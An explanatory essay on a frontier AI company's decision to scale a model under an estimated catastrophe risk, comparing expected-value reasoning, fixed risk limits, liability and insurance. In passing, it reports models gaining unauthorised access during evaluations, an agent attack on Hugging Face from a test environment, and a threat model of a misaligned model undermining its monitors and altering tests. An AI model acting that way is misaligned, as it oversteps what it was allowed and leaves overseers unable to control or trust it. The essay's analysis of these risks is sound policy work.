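# Deciding whether to scale a frontier AI model when the safety team estimates a risk of catastrophe

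## The decision and the numbers in it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build each new one largely by scaling, which means making a model more capable by training it with more computing power, more data or more reinforcement learning (a method that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks). A more capable model can do more useful work but may also be harder to control. Safety researchers worry most about loss of control, a possibly permanent state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, where a system acts on aims that its developers did not intend.

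A company can therefore be able to scale while its own safety staff estimate a small probability of catastrophe and its rivals are a few months behind. The four main answers to what it should do are to weigh the expected gains against the expected losses, to obey a fixed limit on risk however large the gain, to count only the risk it adds to what its rivals impose anyway, or to try to slow down together with them. People who defend different answers often have different decisions or different numbers in mind, so both need to be specified first.

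### Four points at which a company can stop

Scaling a frontier model involves at least four decisions: whether to start a training run, whether to keep it going, whether to use the model inside the company, and whether to release it to customers. A company can approve one of these and refuse the next.

Anthropic provides a clear example of a decision about starting training. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.) *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company kept selling its existing models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026)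 reports that Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company's progress on safety and security disappoints by January. A company at this point knows least about the model, because the model does not exist yet and the safety team has to extrapolate from earlier ones. But it has also spent the least, so refusing costs less than it would later.

Once a run is under way, the company can test partly trained versions and stop if it dislikes what it finds. Runs take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), so the company has time to test, but the later it stops, the more money it loses. Tests can also miss things. Anthropic told prospective investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training which the company may not discover until after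 deployment, and that tests can establish less when a model is aware of being tested, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

Internal use of a model gets less public attention than release, and probably deserves more. The definition of loss of control doesn't require a model to have customers. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned investors that misaligned behaviour in this work could undermine the research, plant vulnerabilities in its systems or in the training of later models, or end with models operating outside its controls. The worry is roughly that a misaligned model gets access to the company's code and weakens the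 software that monitors it. The company then trains a successor on the same compromised systems, with the first model's help. By the time people meet to discuss release, they are relying on tests and logs that the model has had a chance to alter.

No company has reported that whole sequence, but parts of it have some support. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, the model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached a person's private information. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested in a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic found no evidence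 that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, so its incidents provide little evidence about misalignment or irreversibility. They do show that a model can act on the outside world before its developer has released it.

Some companies now decide separately whether to use a new model internally. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next generation, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

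Releasing a model exposes it to many more users, some of them malicious, and to outside scrutiny. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once other people have downloaded them.

### What a risk estimate has to specify

A risk estimate is a probability, or a rating such as "low", that a decision will lead to a particular harm. To be usable, it must specify the harm, the decision, the period and the safeguards in place. "There is a 1% risk from AI" specifies none of these. An estimate that includes all four, and that someone could therefore dispute, is "There is a 1% chance that people irreversibly lose control of this model between the start of training and its retirement, if we train and use it with our present security and monitoring."

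An exchange at Anthropic shows what happens when parts of a risk estimate are left out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. But he considers the risk from today's models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

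The two estimates are consistent because they cover different models. The figure above 10% covers every model that any developer will build in ten years, under whatever safeguards the field turns out to have. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The judgement of "low" covers only current models. Suppose developers make eleven scaling decisions over the decade, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%. If the danger grows as models improve, as Hubinger fears, the risk from today's models could be far below 1% and the ten-year risk could still be above 10%.

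Hubinger's number is therefore not the risk of Anthropic's next training run, and it concerns a somewhat different harm. People could irreversibly lose control of AI and survive, and they could also use an AI system they fully control to kill everyone, so the probability of losing control could be higher or lower than the probability of extinction.

News reports weakened the estimate further through small changes, each of which altered its meaning. Maxwell's headline gave the figure as 10% instead of "more than 10%", and the article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. The Straits Times wrote that AI could kill "humans", leaving out "all".

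Amodei's own figures need the same care. Nolan reports that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a range with no time period. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, recalls that he also warned in September that AI might need only another six to twelve months to gain the ability to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. That warning is about what AI would be able to do, and it gives no probability that AI would do it.

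Estimates also differ in whose models they cover. Absolute risk is the risk that a company's own models pose after its safeguards, whatever other companies do. Total risk is the probability that some developer's model causes the catastrophe. Marginal risk is the risk that a company's models add to what other developers' models already impose. With two developers whose absolute risks are *a* and *b*, and with the two risks independent, the relations are simple:

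- total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*
- marginal risk of the first developer = total risk − *b* = *a*(1 − *b*)

When *b* is small, the marginal risk is nearly all of *a*. A reckless rival makes the first developer's own contribution negligible, as some people expect, only if the two risks are strongly linked or the first developer's conduct changes *b*.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to carry out AI research unaided, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Companies rely on capability thresholds in their safety frameworks because they can test for an ability, while nobody can directly measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Capability thresholds are an imperfect substitute for risk thresholds, because a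 model that crosses one can still pose little risk if its safeguards are strong, and tests can fail to detect that a model has crossed one.

Amodei's essay of November 30 contains both ideas. He proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The promise to stop is closer to a risk threshold, but it includes no number, so it is hard to say what would trigger it.

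### The pressure to go ahead

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, is the most detailed public account of what a frontier company loses by waiting. Companies must disclose what could hurt an investment, and they have good legal reasons to disclose too much, so readers can't judge how probable a danger is from the fact that it is listed. The company's description of how it earns money is better evidence.

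By Ortutay's count, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks. In them, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. Most newspapers found the warning extraordinary, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This matters more to the decision to scale than the page count does, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and everyone else would bear the rest of the harm.

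The company was more open about money. An earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety work took up about 6% of its research computing power during one sample week in July. New models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. In keeping with this, it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself, as The Straits Times points out.

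Anthropic's contracts also give it a reason not to delay scaling. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars, and Mills notes that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company that waits keeps paying for the machines. It can still use them to serve its existing models or do safety research, but customers may leave for a rival with a better model.

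Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors' and affect revenue growth. It also disclosed that it had delayed one pretraining run by more than a month to guard against theft of model weights, so the competitive pressure is strong but not irresistible. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz nevertheless reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

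Profit is not the only motive for scaling. Coxon complained that Anthropic understands the stakes but races anyway because it fears that others would build the same thing less responsibly, and a company with no interest in money could reason the same way.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. They are simple enough to work through by hand, and they let the reader compare the rival answers on the same case.

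Company A can scale now or wait six months. Its safety team estimates a 1% chance of irreversible loss of control if A scales now, and 0.4% if A uses the six months to improve its safeguards first. Waiting would cost A $10 billion, and A is worth $1 trillion. Company B, its rival, will reach the same level of capability in four months, with a 2% risk, or 0.8% if it also waits.

| | Risk if it does not wait | Risk if it waits |
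|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 0.4% |
| Company B | 2% | 0.8% |

"Scaling" here means training the more capable model and then using it. Each percentage is the estimated risk of catastrophe from the start of training to the model's retirement, given the safeguards the company would have when it goes ahead.

The sums of money are realistic in scale. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at 1.5 trillion dollars (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 16.8 billion dollars, so A's cost of waiting is about 60% of that quarter's revenue. That cost may be too low an estimate if customers who leave during the six months never come back. The six-month wait is about four times the minimum delay that Anthropic announced.

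The timing puts A in a bind. If A waits and B does not, B gets there two months before A.

Suppose also that the two risks are independent, so whether A's model escapes control does not change the probability that B's does. This assumption is questionable because frontier companies train their models in similar ways and could share a mistake, but it simplifies the arithmetic. If neither company waits, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. B alone would account for 2%, so A's marginal risk is 0.98 percentage points, compared with its absolute risk of 1%. But B's model does not exist yet when A decides, so someone who counts only the models that rivals have already built would put A's marginal risk at the full 1%.

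The 1% came from five members of A's safety staff, who separately estimated the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The team reported the median. If A's directors see only that number, they will not learn that the highest estimate was 2,000 times the lowest. Taking the median is one way of pooling, which means using a rule to combine several people's probabilities into one. A different rule would have given the directors a different number.

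## Weighing the expected gain against the expected loss

The expected-value answer treats scaling as a bet. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

For Company A in the invented example, this comes down to one comparison. Let *r* be the risk if A scales now, *s* the risk if it waits six months, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *D* the value of whatever the delay costs. Waiting is better if

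(*r* − *s*) × *L* > *D*

A's safety team estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1% if A scales now (*r*) and 0.4% if it waits (*s*), so waiting lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Whether this reduction justifies waiting depends on *L* and *D*, and on whose losses count.

The best argument for deciding this way is that A has no safe option. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths. It might also help against pandemics, wars and other dangers that exist without it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could die from risky surgery but could also die from putting it off.

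A rule that ignores benefits also gives no basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable. If A should refuse a 1% risk, should it also refuse 0.4%, or 0.04%? A company that cared only about minimising risk would never train anything. Even people who want a fixed limit on risk have to set it above zero, and it is hard to see how they could choose the number without some idea of the benefits.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

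In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off with two simple models. In the simpler one, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should start. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

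How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to people who already have a lot, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, called logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. At a coefficient of 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is already 0.12, and society shouldn't start at either coefficient. Jones says he made up these yearly risks, and the important result is how sharply the answer changes with them.

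In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also lets AI halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and includes an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespans doubled |
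|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is low because a coefficient of 2 puts a ceiling on well-being. On Jones's scale, being dead is worth 0, an average American's life today is worth 6, and a life with infinite consumption is worth 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever, going to 7 at once would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually bring them closer to 7 anyway. With Jones's discounting, this halves the advantage of AI, so the maximum justifiable risk also halves, to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

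Longer lives change the result because their value doesn't hit this ceiling. In Jones's words, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because people risk years of life to gain more years of life. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mostly on medicine, unless one believes in something close to logarithmic utility. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents a later model with the same dividing line: if risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

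A's 1% is below every cut-off in the table, but this doesn't show that A should scale now. The table compares using AI with never using it, while A is choosing between scaling now and scaling in six months. Jones says it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it can't. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause is optimal under some assumptions.

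Jones's cut-offs also apply to a single risk taken for the whole gain from AI, but A's next model is only one step towards that gain. Five independent decisions with a 1% risk each carry a combined risk of 4.9%, the most that a society with a risk aversion of 2 should accept for permanent 10% growth. If a company checked each new model against the full cut-off, its total risk could exceed the cut-off even though every model passed.

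### Launching now or later

Bostrom does model the timing of a launch, but he starts, as Jones does, with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

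*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models safety work as reducing the risk year by year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when another month of safety work would save fewer people than die in that month. If the risk halves every year, the paper's table gives a wait of 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20% and 6.8 months for 5%. At 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately unless safety work removes nearly 99% of the risk per year, and even then the wait is under two months.

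A's risk falls from 1% to 0.4% in six months, a rate of 84% a year. By Bostrom's table, A should launch now. This is the most serious argument against waiting in the example, but it depends on a simplified death rate. Because people have 40 years left on average, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 dies each year, or about 100 million out of 8 billion in six months. Waiting six months saves an expected 48 million people (0.6% of 8 billion), fewer than would die during the wait. But at the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 31 million people die in six months, because most people alive are young enough to have decades left. With that death rate, Bostrom's model gives A a best delay of about six months instead of zero.

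Even this comparison overstates the benefit of speed, since it treats A's next model as the one that ends nearly all death. If the model brings that day forward by less than six months, fewer than 31 million people would die because of the delay.

Bostrom's critics mostly object to what he leaves out. He counts only people already alive, although his earlier writing helped to found longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction hard to excuse in a paper that powerful people might use to justify racing. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey, but a calculation about people's interests is less convincing if those people would reject the trade.

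One reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as general support for acceleration. Someone who replied conceded that counting only existing people may not be the right view all things considered, but defended working out one part of a complicated ethics at a time. That seems a fair defence of the research, but it also means that nobody can take the launch dates as advice. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

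### The sum for A's owners and the sum for everyone

A is worth $1 trillion. If a catastrophe wipes out that value, waiting saves its owners an expected $6 billion (0.6% of $1 trillion) but costs them $10 billion. Scaling now therefore leaves them $4 billion better off in expectation.

The loss to society is far larger. Suppose loss of control would kill everyone, each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, and future people don't count. A catastrophe then costs $8,000 trillion, and waiting reduces the expected loss by 0.6% of that, or $48 trillion. Scaling now is justified only if getting the benefits six months earlier is worth more than $48 trillion, or $6,000 for every person alive.

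The price put on a life is fairly low. Jones cites values of around $10 million for a 40-year-old American, which would raise the saving tenfold. Assuming that everyone dies, however, makes the estimate higher. If only one person in ten died, and nothing else of value were lost, the saving would be $4.8 trillion.

Waiting is the better choice unless six months of benefits are worth $48 trillion. Even if the new model stopped all deaths from the day A launched it, the 31 million lives saved would be worth $31 trillion at the same value per life, and the model would still have to produce another $17 trillion in other benefits. A's own $10 billion may overstate what the world loses by waiting, because some of it is revenue that would go to rivals, or understate it, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. But the world's loss would have to be 4,800 times that $10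 billion to make waiting the worse choice.

Both sums use the same probabilities. They differ because A's owners can lose at most $1 trillion, and everyone else bears the remaining $7,999 trillion. A board that cares only about its shareholders' money can therefore choose to scale now even if its arithmetic is correct and it trusts its safety team. The shareholders would die too, but a company's accounts don't include that. Even a decision-maker who counts their own survival may take too much risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to live should accept an even higher risk.

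The private decision is also much closer than the social one. A's owners would prefer to wait if waiting lowered the risk by more than one percentage point or cost them less than $6 billion, so small changes in A's incentives could change their decision.

### Liability and insurance

The standard way to change those incentives is to make a company pay for the harm it does to others. For A to prefer waiting, its loss in a catastrophe would have to exceed $1.67 trillion, because 0.6% of that is $10 billion. This is only about 0.02% of the harm in the example, but a court could not collect it because it is more than A is worth, and no court would exist to collect anything if the catastrophe killed everyone.

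Penalties for smaller incidents don't have this problem. Suppose waiting would also lower the chance of a serious but survivable incident from 50% to 30%. A $20 billion penalty for such an incident would then add $4 billion to the expected cost of going early, equal to the owners' entire advantage from doing so. A can afford $20 billion, so the threat is credible.

California is now testing whether the law can punish incidents of this kind. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face told it. Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it deliberately removed safeguards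 from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known flaws. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Losing control" here means that agents temporarily escaped their developer's control and people later stopped them.

Bonta's main claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that endanger the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July.

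Making the company give up its profits could influence a decision like A's more than making it compensate victims. Compensation depends on how much harm somebody can prove, which may be small when an incident ends well, even if a catastrophe was close. The amount of profit taken would instead depend on what the company gained by hurrying, which is the $10 billion gain in the owners' calculation. A court order to fix the test environment would apply regardless of how that calculation came out.

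The case is only weeks old, though, and California may lose. The penalties may also be too small to matter. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida, in a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. Even at the maximum, it would take 400,000 violations to reach the $4 billion needed to make waiting worthwhile for A's owners. Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive personally, which could matter more, since a person who stands to lose their own money may be more careful than a company that can pass the cost to its shareholders. Lawsuits that depend on what a company could foresee also give companies a reason not to write risk estimates down.

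A legal requirement to insure against harm to others could make A pay today for a remote risk. If an insurer agreed with the safety team's estimates, the fair premium would be 1% of the cover for scaling now and 0.4% for scaling after the wait. With cover of about $670 billion, the premium for scaling now would be $4 billion higher. An insurer would also want to inspect A's safeguards before quoting a price, and a company's board may take an outsider's price more seriously than its own staff's worry. But cover for a catastrophe may not be available, as Anthropic warned its investors. Insurers can also go bankrupt, so they have the same reason as A to ignore losses beyond what they could pay.

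Together, liability and insurance could plausibly lead a company to wait if its decision is as close as A's, but they can't make it take account of a loss of $8,000 trillion. If waiting cost A $100 billion instead of $10 billion, waiting would still be better for society, but the incentives from smaller incidents would have to be more than twenty times as strong to make A wait.

### Learning before an irreversible step

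Besides giving A time to make its model safer, waiting can help A learn more before it decides. A can still scale later if it waits, but it can't undo a permanent loss of control. When a loss is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose 2023 paper Jones cites, showed that it can be optimal to delay adopting a transformative technology if the harm it may cause is partly irreversible.

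A variation on the example shows how much waiting can reduce the risk. Suppose the 1% comes from a 5% chance that A's training method has a hidden flaw and a 20% chance that a flawed model would escape control, while a sound model never would. In six months, A could develop a test that catches 60% of flawed models. If A shelves every model that fails, the chance of running a flawed one drops from 5% to 2%, and the risk drops from 1% to 0.4%. Waiting achieves this reduction without any change to the model. Besides the delay, A faces a 3% chance of having to shelve a model it hoped to sell.

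The six months are useful only if A is prepared to act on what the test finds. Bostrom makes the same point about a model in which developers don't initially know how dangerous their system is and run repeated safety tests. The best plan in that model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

Bostrom also recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after a model exists, because safety researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with their research. Anthropic's six-week delay instead comes before pretraining. Bostrom is probably right that researchers learn more in a week with the finished model than without it. But his plan assumes that developers can safely contain a dangerous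 model while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do in July. A company that isn't confident it can contain the model has a reason to take at least part of the pause before training.

Delay also causes irreversible losses, since people die during the six months and some of A's customers leave for good. Option value is therefore a reason to delay only while the company expects to learn something that could change its mind.

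### Future people

The social sum above left out everyone not yet born. Including them can make the calculation useless. Häggström cites the claim in Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. A's delay lowers the risk by 600,000 times that much, so it would be worth at least 60 trillion lives. No benefit to people alive today could outweigh that, so A should wait for even the tiniest improvement in safety, almost regardless of what they lose by the delay.

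Whether this is an argument for caution depends on how AI affects lifespans. Jones gave the future much more weight in a calculation with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 3. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, which would rule out A's 1%. If AI doubles lifespans, it rises from 26.9% to 91.0%, because future generations would live longer too. A decision-maker can hardly rely on a method that gives 0.9% or 91% depending on a guess about medicine in the distant future.

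Häggström wrote in 2016 that it would make him extremely uneasy if politicians took Bostrom's claim about tiny reductions in risk literally. He now applies the same sentence to Bostrom's timing paper, which leans towards moving quickly. He is uneasy about acting on such calculations at all.

Defenders of expected value can reply that the trouble comes from unlimited stakes, which one can limit by, for example, discounting the future or counting only living people. Any such limit is a moral choice, and the result depends on it. But in A's case, waiting is better even if only living people count. With a modest price on their lives, the delay is worth $48 trillion. Including future people strengthens that conclusion unless one also assumes that an early launch would bring them a large and lasting benefit that a launch six months later would not.

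### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. A defender of expected value can agree, since five minutes is worth very little, and add that a passenger on the way to urgent surgery might accept the same risk.

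But the passengers and Bostrom's heart patient are asked whether they accept the risk. If A scaled early, its owners would keep most of the profit while 8 billion people shared the danger, and nobody has asked those people for their consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he thinks goes a little too far. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

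Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but his paper helps show that no policy has everybody's consent, including leaving things as they are. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want AI sooner than healthy and comfortable people do. If a majority votes to wait, some of the people who wanted AI sooner will die without having agreed to wait.

That is a good reply to anyone who demands unanimity, but it doesn't entitle A to decide for everyone. Most people see a difference between failing to save someone and exposing them to a new danger for profit, but the expected-value formula counts a death the same way in both cases. Its defenders could add a penalty for imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them. If the penalty is finite, a large enough benefit would still justify going ahead. People who think no benefit to A or its customers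 could justify imposing such a risk want a limit on the risk itself.

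## Setting a limit on risk that no gain can override

A company with a fixed limit states in advance the highest probability it will accept of a given harm. It then turns down every option above that limit, however much the option would earn. Suppose Company A's limit is a 0.01% chance of irreversible loss of control between the start of training and the model's retirement. Scaling now carries a 1% risk, 100 times the limit, and scaling in six months carries a 0.4% risk, 40 times the limit. The limit rules out both options, so it no longer matters whether six months of safety work are worth $10 billion.

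A would have to wait much longer. Six months of work reduces the risk to two-fifths of what it was. If every further six months did the same, A would reach its limit after just over two and a half years. That would cost about $50 billion, or more if customers kept leaving.

Here a fixed limit and an expected-value calculation lead to different decisions. If a catastrophe costs $8,000 trillion, the first six months of waiting save the world an expected $48 trillion, but the fifth six-month period saves only $1.2 trillion. Suppose having the model six months sooner is worth $5 trillion to the world. A decision-maker who compares expected gains and losses would wait 18 months and scale at a risk of 0.064%. Under the fixed limit, A must wait at least another year for a reduction in risk that isn't worth the delay by this calculation. Defenders of a limit need a reason to distrust the calculation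 or to think that it leaves something out.

### The case for a fixed limit

One reason to distrust the calculation is that A does it when it badly wants a particular answer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. A's directors would know that refusing to scale costs $10 billion when they heard the 1% estimate, and could easily persuade themselves that 1% is fine. They would have found it easier to choose a low limit two years earlier, when they had no model to sell.

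An early promise to obey a limit on risk helps only if the company can afford to keep it. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic later dropped that commitment. If a company sets a limit and then signs contracts with minimum payments for computing power, it may find the limit too expensive to obey.

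The calculation may leave out consent. A limit doesn't solve that problem, because any limit above zero still exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. But it caps the risk that A can impose on them, and the cap doesn't rise with A's profits. If scaling earned A's owners $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, their own calculation would justify a far larger risk to everyone else, but the limit would stay at 0.01%.

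The benefits of AI still matter when someone sets the limit. Koessler and colleagues say that larger benefits can justify a higher one. They found that regulators choose limits by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, or by copying other industries. Less often, regulators weigh costs and benefits. Defenders of limits can therefore answer the objection that a rule without benefits has no basis for choosing a number. The answer is only partly satisfying, because deriving a limit from costs and benefits still requires people to settle every dispute about the value of lives and of the future. But they settle those disputes once, for a whole class of decisions, rather than in the week before a launch.

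### Nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits, and Koessler and colleagues collected several of them:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
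| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year; acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation figure amounts to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

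None of these numbers is legally binding. The aviation figure comes from a 1988 advisory circular in which the Federal Aviation Administration explained how manufacturers could comply with its rules. The regulation requires such failures to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. British nuclear inspectors use their figures as targets when they assess a plant, while the binding duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals as policy and uses them to judge whether plants need new general requirements. The numbers still matter in practice because nobody may operate an airliner or a nuclear plant without a regulator's approval.

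By these standards, A's limit is lenient. If loss of control killed everyone, a 0.01% risk would expose each person on Earth to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. That is the highest yearly risk that British nuclear inspectors will tolerate for a member of the public, and A would be imposing it on 8 billion people at once. The expected number of deaths at A's limit is 800,000, compared with 0.1 a year at the upper British limit for dangerous substances. Keeping the expected number at 0.1 with 8 billion lives at stake would require a limit of about 1 in 80 billion, and nobody could show that an AI model meets it. A therefore can't get a workable limit by copying another industry, but the comparison does show that 1% is far above what regulators elsewhere accept, even for much smaller disasters.

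Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and the operator needs to do nothing more if the risk is below the lower one. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

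Suppose A has reached 0.01% and another safeguard would lower the risk to 0.009%. If a catastrophe costs $8,000 trillion, that reduction is worth $80 billion. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, A should add the safeguard if it costs less than $80 billion. Under ALARP, A would probably have to add it even for $100 billion, because that cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly.

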